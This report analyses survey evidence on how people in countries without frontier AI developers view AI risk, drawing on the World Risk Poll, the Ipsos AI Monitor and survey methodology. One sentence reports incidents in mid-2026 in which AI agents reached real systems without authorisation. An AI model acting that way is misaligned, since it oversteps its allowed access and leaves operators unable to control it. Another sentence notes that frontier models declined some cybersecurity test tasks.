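# How people in countries without frontier AI developers see the risks of advanced AI

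## Which countries are meant, and what surveys of AI risk measure

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which can hold a conversation, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Very few companies train such models, and nearly all of them are in the United States and China. Most of the people the models will affect live in other countries. Pollsters have been asking some of them about AI since at least 2019, and the results can seem contradictory, with people hopeful in one poll and frightened in the next. Much of the contradiction arises because pollsters surveyed different groups of people and asked them different questions.

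### Where the frontier is

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. A non-frontier country is one where no such company has its headquarters or main research base. Both definitions are relative, so a company can stop being a frontier developer within months if its rivals improve their models faster.

Capability is a better guide than computing power to whether a country has a frontier developer, but lawmakers tend to want something they can measure in advance. The text of California's law on frontier models, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. As computing gets cheaper, firms well behind the leaders will eventually cross that fixed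 threshold. The legislators evidently foresaw this, since they told a state department to recommend updates to the definition every year from 2027.

This report counts China as a frontier country alongside the United States because several Chinese companies train models that come closer to the American ones than any other country's do, though a very strict reading would include only the United States. In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, published version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests in knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. Anthropic and OpenAI, both of San Francisco, held the top five places, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58 and GPT-6 Astra second at 57. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50. The best Chinese model with open weights (weights that anyone can download and run, now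 or soon) was Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Claude Fable 5.2 has since overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon for first place, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, so the lead is passing between American companies.

France shows that a country can have an AI company without having a frontier developer. Mistral, in Paris, trains its own models from scratch. Its newest, Large 4, has about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Mistral trained it in Europe and has released the weights. The company calls it the best open model built in the West, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Large 4 scores 26.0 on version 5 of the index, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, who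 copies the totals from Artificial Analysis. That is less than half the score of Claude Opus 5.5 and 20 points below Kimi.

Like any composite, the index hides a model's strengths on individual tests. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that Large 4 scored about 82% on one demanding cybersecurity test, ahead of the Chinese models in the comparison. OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships scored 0% and 1% on the same test, but they declined some of the cybersecurity tasks, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability. Mistral is a serious company some distance behind the frontier, and France is a non-frontier country.

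By the same comparison, neither Canada nor South Korea has a frontier developer. Tom's Hardware noted that Artificial Analysis, using an earlier version of the index, called Large 4 the "most intelligent model from outside the US and China", so the best Canadian or Korean model on that index scored lower still. Both countries are close to the industry in other ways. Canada has Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses, and its universities did much of the early work on deep learning. South Korea has several companies that train their own models, and its factories make memory chips that the frontier developers need. Some people in these countries, such as Korean engineers, may feel closer to the frontier than some Americans do.

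The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has its headquarters and much of its research in London but belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company. Whether Britain counts as a frontier country depends on whether developers are classified by where they do their research or by who owns them. Artificial Analysis must count Gemini as American, since it ranked Mistral first outside the US and China. British figures are best read as a middle case, not as a proxy for opinion in countries like Norway or New Zealand.

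### Five things that polls call risk

Perceived risk is how likely, severe or worrying people say a harm is, as distinct from its actual probability. People can rate the same harm high on one of these measures and low on another. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describes a survey of 400 registered American voters in October 2023 that asked about likelihood and impact separately. Respondents thought information warfare, loss of privacy and economic instability more likely than not within a decade or two. The harms they rated most severe included the collapse of civilisation and human extinction, so a headline about "the AI risk people fear most" could refer to a harm from either list.

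Dreksler and colleagues multiplied the average likelihood of each harm by its average impact, which put information warfare and cyber attacks near the top. This is a reasonable first pass, but if the people who find a harm likely also find it grave, the product of the two averages is lower than the average of each person's own product, and it hides a small group with very pessimistic views.

Other surveys ask how worried people are. In 2023 YouGov asked about a thousand registered American voters, for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, how concerned they were about various outcomes, and 50% were very or extremely concerned about AI causing human extinction. These voters don't necessarily expect extinction. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can honestly answer "extremely concerned", because, as Dreksler and colleagues point out, such questions rarely make clear whether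 people should allow for how unlikely the event is or say how much it would concern them if it happened.

Other pollsters ask people to weigh harms against benefits, so respondents can see a large danger and still expect larger benefits. The market research company Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% agreed that these products and services make them nervous. The two figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% must have been nervous and still seen more benefits than drawbacks.

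Finally, salience is how high an issue ranks among the things people care about, and a question about AI alone cannot measure it. When the polling firm Public First put AI in a list with nuclear war, terrorism, climate change and a pandemic in early 2023, British and American respondents worried less about AI than about any of those. Dreksler and colleagues warn that readers may therefore conclude too much from stand-alone questions. They also expected concern to grow, so the ranking is probably out of date.

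Even when the kind of question is the same, the size of the harm varies. The Californian law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. Most survey research on the subject, and the chapters on Australia and Norway, use the term for much larger harm, comparable to a major pandemic or a nuclear war. They use "existential risk" for the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future.

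### Me, my country, humanity

People's answers also depend on who might be harmed. In a 2023 YouGov survey of British adults, 64% thought automation would destroy more jobs than it created, but only 14% were very or fairly worried about AI's impact on their own current job. Not all of this gap is about who is harmed, since the first question measured a prediction and the second measured worry. Stanford HAI found a similar pattern in the Ipsos data, where the questions were more closely matched. People in North America and Europe were more hopeful about AI's effect on their own job than about its effect on the job market.

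People can judge the risks of AI to themselves, to their country or to humanity, and for people far from the developers the country level is of most interest. National self-assessment is their judgement of their own country's exposure to AI, its preparedness and its influence. For example, a Norwegian might believe that advanced AI (systems at or beyond the present frontier, including hypothetical ones that exceed human ability) endangers everybody, that Norway would cope better than most countries, and that Norway's decisions will make no difference. A question about whether AI is "a risk" would capture only one of these beliefs, and it would be unclear which one. Many of the worry questions in the literature also do not specify whether respondents should answer for themselves or on behalf of society.

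### Who answers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because researchers drew names at random from a population register. An online panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, and the pollster weights their answers so that the mix of ages, sexes and regions matches the population. Weighting corrects only for differences the pollster has measured, and people who join an online panel may well be more at ease with technology than people of the same age who do not.

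Most surveys in this field use online panels because they are cheap. Among 112 studies in the database that Dreksler and colleagues used, 18% had probability samples, 39% adjusted an online sample in some way and 43% made no adjustment. Relying on online samples is a bigger problem in poorer countries, where people who are online are younger, more urban and better educated than the rest of the population. Stanford HAI gives the example of Nigeria in a 47-country survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Any comparison between hopeful poor countries and nervous rich ones needs to account for this difference in who is sampled.

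Panels can also make rare beliefs look more common than they are. Researchers at Pew found that 4 to 7% of respondents from opt-in online sources gave bogus answers, which consistently leaned towards the positive option. Errors of that size barely affect a result of 60%, but if 6% of a panel say that AI will certainly wipe out humanity, it may be that none of them believe it.

### What the answer options do

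"Don't know" is an honest answer to many questions about AI, but only about 11% of the questions in the same database offered it. Without that option, people usually choose another answer. Where it was offered, readers should check whether the reported percentages include the people who chose it. In a multi-country survey of October 2022, 45% disagreed that AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, 29% agreed and 26% were unsure. Excluding the unsure raises the share who disagreed to 61%, which turns a minority into a majority without any change in opinion.

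Offering a middle option can change the results even more. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked adults in 2023 to weigh AI's risks and benefits, 28% saw more risks, 14% saw more benefits and 43% thought them equal. Without the middle option, either view could have had a majority, depending on how that 43% answered. The share seeing more risks could have been anywhere from 28% to 71%, and the share seeing more benefits anywhere from 14% to 57%.

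Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, can also distort comparisons between countries because it varies with education and culture. A country may appear both more excited and more nervous about AI than its neighbours simply because its people are more inclined to agree. The Ipsos questions use this agree-or-disagree format. Surveys can reduce the problem by having respondents choose between two opposed statements. Researchers can also compare countries on the difference between responses to a hopeful item and a fearful one, which largely cancels out a general tendency to agree.

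### How large a difference has to be

Even a perfect random sample misses the true figure by some amount. For a share *p* among *n* respondents, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

With *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.5, the value that gives the widest margin, the margin of error is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. If the researchers drew many such samples, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true share.

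Most claims about countries concern a gap between two samples, and the gap has a wider margin because both ends of it can be off:

margin of the difference = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂ )

For two samples of 1,000 with shares near 50%, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.4 percentage points. So if 52% of Australians and 49% of Canadians call AI a serious threat, the gap is too small to establish a difference between the countries. The margin shrinks to about 2.6 points when the shares are near 10%. Margins are larger for subgroups, and for a single share among 250 young men in one sample, the margin is about 6 points.

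These figures are lower limits. Weighting makes a sample behave as if it were smaller, and if it reduces the effective sample by a third on each side, the 4.4 points become 5.4. The formula does not strictly apply to online panels, since it assumes random selection and leaves out any bias in who joined. In a league table of thirty countries there are 435 pairs, and if opinion were identical in all thirty, about 22 pairs would still differ "significantly" by chance.

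### Distance, and the choice of cases

Psychological distance is how far away something feels in place, in time, socially or in likelihood. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think about distant things more abstractly and near things more concretely. For someone in a country without frontier developers, AI can be distant in all four ways: the companies are abroad, the worst harms lie in the future, the people in charge are strangers, and the whole prospect may seem far-fetched. But a student in Wellington who talks to a chatbot every evening may feel that AI is close. Whether living far from the developers changes how people judge the risk is an empirical question.

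Little of the evidence covers the countries and the kind of AI most relevant here. Of the survey questions from 2014 to 2023 available to Dreksler and colleagues, 31% covered only the United States, and fewer than 10% covered only countries of the Global South. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies and found almost no empirical work on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability).

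Seven bodies of evidence come closest to filling the gap. Three are international: the World Risk Poll, the Ipsos AI Monitor, and the polls by Pew and Public First. Each covers several countries, frontier and non-frontier, using the same questions. The other four come from Australia (two sets), New Zealand and Norway, where researchers have asked about catastrophe, threats to the nation or superintelligence in more detail than the international polls do. All three countries are rich and well connected, so if their people see AI differently from Americans, poverty is unlikely to be the reason. But poorer countries appear only in the international polls, and the polls that rely on online panels are weakest in those countries.

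Most of the fieldwork was also done before the incidents of July to September 2026, in which AI agents (models that act on computer systems by themselves) reached real systems without authorisation. Before then, respondents were mostly judging a danger they had only heard about. Research cited by Dreksler and colleagues found that opinion of nuclear power worsened after the Fukushima accident, by an amount that depended on people's earlier beliefs and whom they trusted. Opinion of AI may have worsened in a similar way after the 2026 incidents, but surveys from 2019 or 2025 are too early to show it.

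## The World Risk Poll of 2019 and 2021: will AI harm people in this country?

The World Risk Poll, sponsored by a British safety charity, provides the broadest evidence on how people see AI's effect on their own country. Gallup, an American polling company, interviewed people in more than a hundred countries about dangers such as unsafe water and accidents at work. The survey included a question about AI in 2019 and a reworded version in 2021.

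Both waves of the poll took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most respondents had never talked to a capable chatbot, and many probably thought of AI as a robot in a film or the assistant on a phone. Their answers are therefore useful mainly as a baseline.

### The question and the interviews

In the first wave, interviewers asked whether each of three technologies would "mostly help or mostly harm people in this country in the next 20 years", according to the report by the poll's sponsor, Lloyd's Register Foundation (2019). They asked about genetically modified food first, then nuclear power, then "machines or robots that can think and make decisions, often known as artificial intelligence". They also invited people to say if they had no opinion.

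The words "in this country" make the question unusually well suited to non-frontier countries. A Kenyan had to answer about people in Kenya, not about humanity or her own job. Inviting respondents to say they had no opinion was also sensible, since many had never been online. But like other questions that weigh harms against benefits, this one is poor at measuring how severe a harm people expect, because someone who worries only about factory jobs can answer "mostly harm".

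In 2019 only 8% of people in Chad, 9% in Niger and 11% in Ethiopia had used the internet in the previous month, so an online panel would have missed nearly everyone there. *Global Attitudes Towards AI, Machine Learning & Automated Decision Making* (Neudert, Knuutila and Howard, 2020), an Oxford analysis, describes how Gallup's interviewers instead walked random routes in some countries to select households, then picked one resident of each at random. In other countries they called telephone numbers generated at random or drawn from a listing. Between 8 May 2019 and 17 January 2020 they interviewed probability samples of at least 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 142 countries, 154,195 people in total.

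A probability sample still depends on who agrees to take part. The median response rate was 80% in Middle and Western Africa and 6% in North America. The World Risk Poll is therefore most reliable in the countries where online polls are weakest, and its North American results come from the small share of people who agreed to be interviewed.

The second wave covered 125,911 people in 121 countries, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022). Covid restrictions disrupted the fieldwork. If interviewers had to switch from the home visits of 2019 to phone calls in some countries, they would have missed people without phones, which could shift the results in poor countries.

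Gallup planned to run the poll every two years for eight years, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll Data* includes interviews from 2023. It is unclear whether the 2023 or 2025 questionnaire repeated the AI question, so for now the series has two data points, 2019 and 2021, both from before ChatGPT's release.

### 2019: the Americas worried, China hopeful

Neudert and colleagues weighted each country by its population and found that 40% of people worldwide expected AI mostly to help and 30% expected it mostly to harm. The expectation of harm was most common in Latin America and the Caribbean, where 49% expected harm and 26% expected help. In North America, 47% expected harm, but 41% expected help. In Europe, 43% expected harm and 38% expected help.

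In East Asia, 59% expected AI mostly to help and 11% expected it mostly to harm. China had the lowest "mostly harm" figure in the world, at 9%. The two findings are nearly the same, because the regional average is weighted by population and most people in the region live in China.

In 2019, more Africans expected AI to help (41%) than to harm (31%). National income made almost no difference that year. Lloyd's Register Foundation reported that 44% of people in high-income economies and 45% in low-income economies said AI would mostly help. Occupation mattered more, as 47% of business executives and government officials expected help and 36% expected harm, compared with 35% and 42% of construction and manufacturing workers. Farmers, fishermen and other agricultural workers were the least likely to expect harm (28%), but 17% answered "don't know".

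### 2021: East Africa worried, Scandinavia hopeful

In the second wave 39% of people worldwide said AI would mostly help, 28% said it would mostly harm, and 2% said neither. Another 22% had no opinion and 8% did not know or refused to answer. Eastern Asia was again the most hopeful region, with 57% expecting help and 13% expecting harm. In Eastern Africa 51% expected harm and 22% expected help. Among the countries that Lloyd's Register Foundation singled out, Tanzania was the most negative, with 62% expecting harm, followed by Kenya and Uganda, both at 57%.

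Eastern Africa was the only region where a majority expected AI to harm people in their country. *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence*, a press release from Lloyd's Register Foundation, claims that "clear majorities" expected harm across the low-income regions, but the full report puts the share at 33% to 37% in the other African regions and in Southern Asia. More people in those regions expected harm than help, and about a third took neither side.

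In 2021, unlike in 2019, people in poorer countries were warier of AI than those in richer ones. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms* reports that 35% of people in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income countries expected harm. Internet access made a larger difference. Of people with access, 44% expected help and 26% expected harm, while of those without it, 28% expected help and 32% expected harm. Schooling does not account for the whole gap. Among all people with primary education or less, 34% expected help, compared with 43% of those in this group who had internet access.

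These worldwide comparisons mix differences between people with differences between countries. Many of the world's internet users live in China, where optimism is high, and many people who are offline live in Southern Asia and Africa. The foundation compared people with similar schooling, but a fairer test would also compare people within the same country.

### What the "don't know" answers hide

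A net score condenses the two main answers into one number:

net score = % mostly help − % mostly harm

For the world in 2021 it is 39 − 28 = +11, and for Eastern Asia it is 57 − 13 = +44. But the net score ignores everyone who took neither side, and so does a headline such as "28% fear harm". A second calculation leaves those people out and asks how the rest divided:

harm among those who took a side = % mostly harm ÷ (% mostly help + % mostly harm)

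Among people who expected AI to either help or harm, 42% worldwide (28 ÷ 67) and 19% in Eastern Asia (13 ÷ 70) expected harm. The 28% figure alone therefore understates how divided people with a view were. The adjustment can also show differences between regions where similar shares of people expect harm. In 2021 the share was 33% in Northern Africa and 34% in Northern America, but only 23% of North Africans expected help, so 59% of those who took a side expected harm, compared with 51% in Northern America.

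Neither version is the correct one. Leaving out people without an opinion assumes they would have divided like everyone else, but people who had never heard of AI might have answered differently.

The table applies both calculations to the ten countries with the highest net scores in 2021, and adds the United States for comparison.

| Country, 2021 | Mostly help (%) | Mostly harm (%) | Net score | Harm among those who took a side (%) |
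|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 70 | 15 | +55 | 18 |
| Japan | 62 | 13 | +49 | 17 |
| Finland | 67 | 19 | +48 | 22 |
| Sweden | 58 | 14 | +44 | 19 |
| China | 56 | 13 | +43 | 19 |
| Germany | 59 | 20 | +39 | 25 |
| Norway | 56 | 18 | +38 | 24 |
| Estonia | 57 | 20 | +37 | 26 |
| Denmark | 54 | 18 | +36 | 25 |
| Iceland | 48 | 14 | +34 | 23 |
| United States | 32 | 34 | −2 | 52 |

The exact order means little. A net score has a wider margin of error than a single percentage, because a person who moves from "harm" to "help" changes it twice:

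margin of the net score = 1.96 × √( ( *p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² ) / *n* )

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of respondents who answered "help" and "harm". For a country with Norway's shares and 1,000 interviews, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. For the gap between two such countries, it is about 7 points, so Germany, Norway, Estonia and Denmark are too close to rank. The gap between the United States and any of the ten is far too large to be due to chance.

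### A steady average over shifting regions

Among countries surveyed in both waves, the share of people expecting AI to help fell from 40% to 39%, and the share expecting it to harm fell from 30% to 28%. The worldwide results were similar, as Lloyd's Register Foundation said, but the regional results changed considerably. The next table covers regions that appear in both the Oxford analysis and the 2021 report, though the countries in each region were not always the same.

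| Region | Help / harm, 2019 (%) | Harm among those who took a side, 2019 (%) | Help / harm, 2021 (%) | Harm among those who took a side, 2021 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 59 / 11 | 16 | 57 / 13 | 19 |
| Southeast Asia | 37 / 25 | 40 | 33 / 27 | 45 |
| South Asia | 31 / 33 | 52 | 31 / 36 | 54 |
| Middle East | 38 / 33 | 46 | 32 / 32 | 50 |
| Central Asia | 36 / 34 | 49 | 33 / 28 | 46 |
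| North America | 41 / 47 | 53 | 33 / 34 | 51 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 26 / 49 | 65 | 30 / 34 | 53 |

In North America, the share expecting AI to cause harm fell from 47% in 2019 to 34% in 2021, and the share expecting it to help fell as well. The share who took neither side rose from 12% to a third, while those who took a side divided almost exactly as before.

Opinion changed more in Europe and Africa, and in opposite directions. In 2019 more Europeans expected AI to harm people than to help them. By 2021 more expected help than harm in all three European regions, with the widest margin in Northern and Western Europe (48% to 27%). In Africa more people expected help than harm in 2019, but by 2021 more expected harm in every region.

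Opinion may have moved that far in two years, with a pandemic in between, but changes in the survey are at least as likely an explanation. Gallup's survey included Ethiopia in 2019 but not in 2021, which alters the East African average. The 2021 question also described machines that decide "on their own", which may sound more alarming, though it is hard to see why this wording would make Africans more worried and Europeans less so.

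The order of the questions could explain such a split. In 2019 the AI question followed questions about genetically modified food and nuclear power, both contested technologies. Europeans and people in the Americas disliked modified food, while East Africans on balance favoured it, and nuclear power was also more popular in low-income economies than in high-income ones. Some of that feeling may have carried over into the answers about AI. In 2021 the AI question followed others about stolen personal data and driverless cars. The direction of change in Europe, Africa and Latin America fits this explanation, but people in the Middle East and Central Asia were also hostile to modified food in 2019, and their answers on AI barely changed. Only the 2021 wave supports the claim that people in poor regions distrust AI. In later online polls, people in poorer countries have tended to be more hopeful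 about AI than people in rich ones.

### Are people more hopeful where AI is made?

*A Digital World*, the summary of the 2021 results from the poll's sponsor, Lloyd's Register Foundation, notes that views were more positive in countries leading the development of AI, "suggesting familiarity may play a role". The full report adds that, economically, people in leading countries can expect growth and wealth from the technology, while people in countries that adopt it late are only customers and get the disruption with less of the gain.

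If this is right, people who live far from the developers should be more fearful, and the evidence from East Asia supports this. The foundation counts China, Japan and South Korea among the leaders in AI, and all three are in the top five by net score. Respondents in China may have been reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Gallup could not ask about discrimination there, which suggests that interviewers were restricted. But such reluctance cannot explain the even higher scores in Japan and South Korea.

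The United States does not fit the theory. In 2019, 47% of North Americans expected AI mostly to harm people in their country, and most North Americans live in the United States. In 2021, Americans were split 32% to 34%, though the United States and China had led the world in private investment in AI since 2013. The net scores of China and the United States, the two frontier countries, were 45 points apart, so having frontier developers cannot by itself explain opinion in both.

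The theory also fits poorly with the countries without frontier developers, which make up nine of the ten most hopeful. The foundation can reasonably call Japan, South Korea and Germany leaders, since all three were in the top ten for private investment. Estonia and Iceland, which has fewer than 400,000 people, would be much harder to call leaders. Norwegians, whose country has no frontier developer, were much more hopeful than Americans.

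Lloyd's Register Foundation suggested religion as the reason Americans were less hopeful about AI. Worldwide, people who said religion was important in their daily lives were less hopeful about AI. In the United States, 58% of people called religion important, compared with 31% in Northern and Western Europe and 17% in Eastern Asia. Among Americans, 25% of those who called religion important expected AI to help, compared with 43% of the rest.

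By a rough calculation, religion accounts for at most about a third of the gap between the United States, where 32% expected AI to help, and Northern and Western Europe, where 48% did. If only 31% of Americans were religious, as in Northern and Western Europe, and religious and other Americans kept their present opinions, the share expecting help would be 0.31 × 25 + 0.69 × 43, or about 37%. If 17% were religious, as in Eastern Asia, the share would be 40%, still far below that region's 57%. Even among Americans who did not find religion important, 43% expected help, less than the overall share in Northern and Western Europe.

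Explaining these views by familiarity with AI runs into the same difficulty. Internet access was associated with optimism in the worldwide figures for 2021, but in 2019 North America had the highest internet use of any region, at 90%, and nearly the highest share of people expecting harm from AI. Internet use in Eastern Africa was 21% that year, and Africans as a whole were more hopeful than Europeans. Internet access is also a weak measure of familiarity with AI, particularly in years when few people anywhere had knowingly used AI.

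Trust in scientists may be a better explanation. Lloyd's Register Foundation compared the 2019 answers with a 2018 index of trust from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, and found that people expected more harm from AI in countries where they trusted scientists less. Trust in scientists can be high with or without a frontier developer in the country, so this explanation is consistent with Finns being hopeful and Americans being divided. But the foundation compared national averages for only one year of the poll, and the pattern could be due to something else related to trust, such as satisfaction with government.

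## The Ipsos AI Monitor: nervous rich countries and hopeful poorer ones

In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people in poorer countries were warier of AI than people in richer ones. The AI Monitor, an online survey that Ipsos has run five times since late 2021, has found roughly the opposite every time. The latest wave covered 32 countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely than others to be excited about AI and to see more benefits than drawbacks in it, while people in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous.

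### The panels and the questions

Ipsos conducted the first wave for the World Economic Forum between 19 November and 3 December 2021, surveying about 19,500 people in 28 countries. Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022) describes the method. Ipsos surveyed people on its online platform, about 1,000 in each of eleven countries and 500 in each of the other seventeen. Nobody over 74 took part, and the minimum age was 16 in most countries and 18 in a few. Ipsos estimates that results are accurate to within 3.5 percentage points for the larger samples and 5 for the smaller ones, so a gap of less than about 7 points between two countries with 500 respondents each may be due to chance.

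In 16 of the 28 countries, Ipsos considers the sample representative of adults under 75. In the other 12 (Brazil, Chile, China, Colombia, India, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey), the respondents were more urban, better educated or richer than the population, and Ipsos advises readers to treat them as the "connected" part of it. Nearly all the poorer countries are in this second group. Ipsos's worldwide figures are plain averages of the country results, so Ireland counts as much as India.

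Respondents first read a short definition of AI. In the Spanish version, Ipsos' *Opiniones y expectativas globales sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2022), it describes AI as computers and robots doing things that traditionally require human intelligence. Respondents then say how much they agree with a series of statements, including "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Since 2023, the survey has included a matching statement that ends in "excited".

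Neither statement mentions catastrophe, the respondent's country or the future. People may say they are nervous because a shop is tracking them, because a chatbot gave them wrong medical advice or because they fear human extinction. Someone who expects a disaster in twenty years but likes the translation app on her phone may say she is not nervous. The AI Monitor is good evidence of how people feel about the AI they encounter as customers, but only indirect evidence of how they see the risks of advanced AI.

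### A jump, then a standstill

The table shows the averages for the first four waves.

| Wave | Fieldwork | Countries | Nervous (%) | Excited (%) | More benefits than drawbacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nov–Dec 2021 | 28 | 39 | – | 52 |
| 2023 | mid-2023 | 31 | 52 | 54 | 54 |
| 2024 | Apr–May 2024 | 32 | 50 | 53 | 55 |
| 2025 | Mar–Apr 2025 | 30 | 53 | 52 | 59 |

Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* reported that nervousness rose by 13 points between the first two waves, more than any other measure. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two-thirds of the way through the 18 months between the two waves. A later report, Ipsos (2024), puts the rise at 12 points, perhaps because the set of countries had changed, and adds that nervousness rose in every country for which Ipsos had a trend. This suggests a worldwide cause, and ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, though two surveys 18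 months apart cannot rule out others. The share of people who said they knew which products and services use AI barely changed, going from 50% to 51%.

Since then the average has hardly moved. When it fell from 52% to 50% in 2024, Ipsos suggested that worry had either peaked as people got used to the tools or reached a plateau from which it might rise again. But Ipsos had also added China, where only 34% were nervous, and Switzerland to the survey that year. In the 30 countries with figures for both years, the average fell by less, from 51.9% to 51.0%.

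The next year's apparent rise is just as doubtful. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 53% were nervous, Stanford HAI reports 52% for the same survey, and the number of countries had dropped to 30. Ipsos (2025) called nervousness "mostly flat". In 2026, almost equal numbers of people were again excited and nervous, and Ipsos concluded that attitudes had changed little since the sudden shift between 2022 and 2023.

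The share of people who said that AI products and services had already changed their lives rose from 50% in 2024 to 54% in 2026. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose in each wave up to 2025. Nervousness also rose after 2021, so it is a poor summary of what people think of AI overall.

### The same people, excited and nervous

Ipsos reports that more people are now both excited and nervous about AI. Wherever the two shares add up to more than 100%, some people must feel both. In Thailand in 2024, 76% were excited and 52% were nervous, so at least 28% were both. The minimum overlap was 24% in Indonesia, 23% in Turkey and 20% in Singapore. In the United States the two shares added up to 98%, so it is possible, though unlikely, that no American felt both. Some of the Thai overlap may reflect a tendency to agree with survey statements.

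To reduce its effect, the next table shows the excited share minus the nervous share in each region. The regional figures are simple averages of the 2024 country figures, for which Ipsos interviewed 23,685 people.

| Countries, 2024 | Nervous (%) | Excited (%) | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, United States | 65 | 39 | −26 |
| Ten countries of continental Europe | 47 | 42 | −5 |
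| Japan, Singapore, South Korea | 40 | 61 | +21 |
| Six countries of Latin America | 49 | 59 | +10 |
| China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | 47 | 73 | +26 |
| South Africa, Turkey | 54 | 66 | +12 |

Continental Europeans were no more nervous about AI than Latin Americans or people in the five poorer Asian countries, but fewer of them were excited. The usual summary, that rich countries are nervous and poorer ones hopeful, is therefore only half right. Among the rich countries, only the English-speaking group was much more nervous than the poorer countries, which makes language a rival explanation to income. In the two frontier countries, 64% of people were nervous and 34% excited in the United States, compared with 34% nervous and 80% excited in China.

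Rich Asian countries do not fit the income pattern either. South Koreans were more excited than Mexicans (73% against 70%) and less nervous (40% against 48%). Japanese respondents were the least nervous of all, at 25%, but another 21% took neither side on that question. In 2025 Ipsos described Japan as an outlier, neither excited nor nervous.

### Why people in poorer countries might be more hopeful

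Within countries, richer people seem less wary of AI, and any explanation of the differences between countries based on income has to account for this. In the first wave, 57% of people in their country's top income group trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies, compared with 50% of all respondents. In 2026, 70% of workers with higher incomes said AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 54% of those in low-income households.

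A common suggestion is that people in poorer countries see AI as a shortcut to development. Where doctors and teachers are scarce, a cheap AI service may be better than anything available now, while in a rich country it competes with services that already work. The 2025 results give this some support, since the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand and Indonesia, tended to be those where most people expected it to benefit the economy. But general optimism about the future could explain both the excitement and the economic expectations.

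The first wave allows a better test, because Ipsos asked whether AI would improve each of thirteen areas of life. If people saw AI as a short cut to development, their hopes should be highest where their country lags most, perhaps in education or income. In India, Peru, Malaysia and Argentina, the share expecting improvement hardly varied from one area to the next. Answers from Italians and Americans varied sharply. For example, 72% of Americans thought AI would make things better in their home, while 16% thought so for their freedom and legal rights. The even answers in the other four countries look more like general goodwill towards technology, or a habit of choosing the positive option, than a considered view about development.

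Exposure to job loss is another possible reason for the nervousness in rich countries. Their workers may well be more exposed, because rich countries have more of the office work that language models can do, but the survey gives little sign that they feel more exposed. In 2024, the people who expected the most change at work were in hopeful countries. In Indonesia, 87% thought it likely that AI would change how they did their job within five years, as did 81% in Thailand and 80% in China, compared with 43% in Germany and 38% in the Netherlands. Expecting change doesn't necessarily mean fearing it, and across all 32 countries more people thought AI would make their job better (37%) than worse (16%).

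The last proposed explanation is that people in rich countries have heard more about the dangers of AI. They do seem to have heard more about AI in general. The technology news site Futurism reports that, in a 25-country Pew Research Center survey, about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard "a lot" about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. But in the same survey, better-educated people and people who are online almost constantly were more likely to be excited about AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing more makes people afraid. The question is not settled, because Futurism also mentions earlier research in which trust in AI fell as people learned more about it. Few surveys separate hearing about AI from hearing about its dangers.

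Ipsos also found that median age did not explain why some countries were more hopeful than others. Trust in the government to regulate AI was a better explanation, since it was high in many of the excited countries and very low in the United States.

### Singapore

Singapore is one of the richest countries in the world and has no frontier developer, but its people are hopeful about AI. In 2024, 64% of Singaporeans were excited about AI products and services and 66% saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 34% and 39% of Americans. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that in 2025 more than 80% of respondents in each of Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia said AI would profoundly change their lives within three to five years.

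Singapore's result matters for the income pattern because the usual doubt about online panels barely applies there. Nearly everyone in the city is online, so a panel has no large rural population to miss. A rich public can evidently be hopeful about AI, and Singapore is closer in its hope to its poorer neighbours than to countries with similar incomes.

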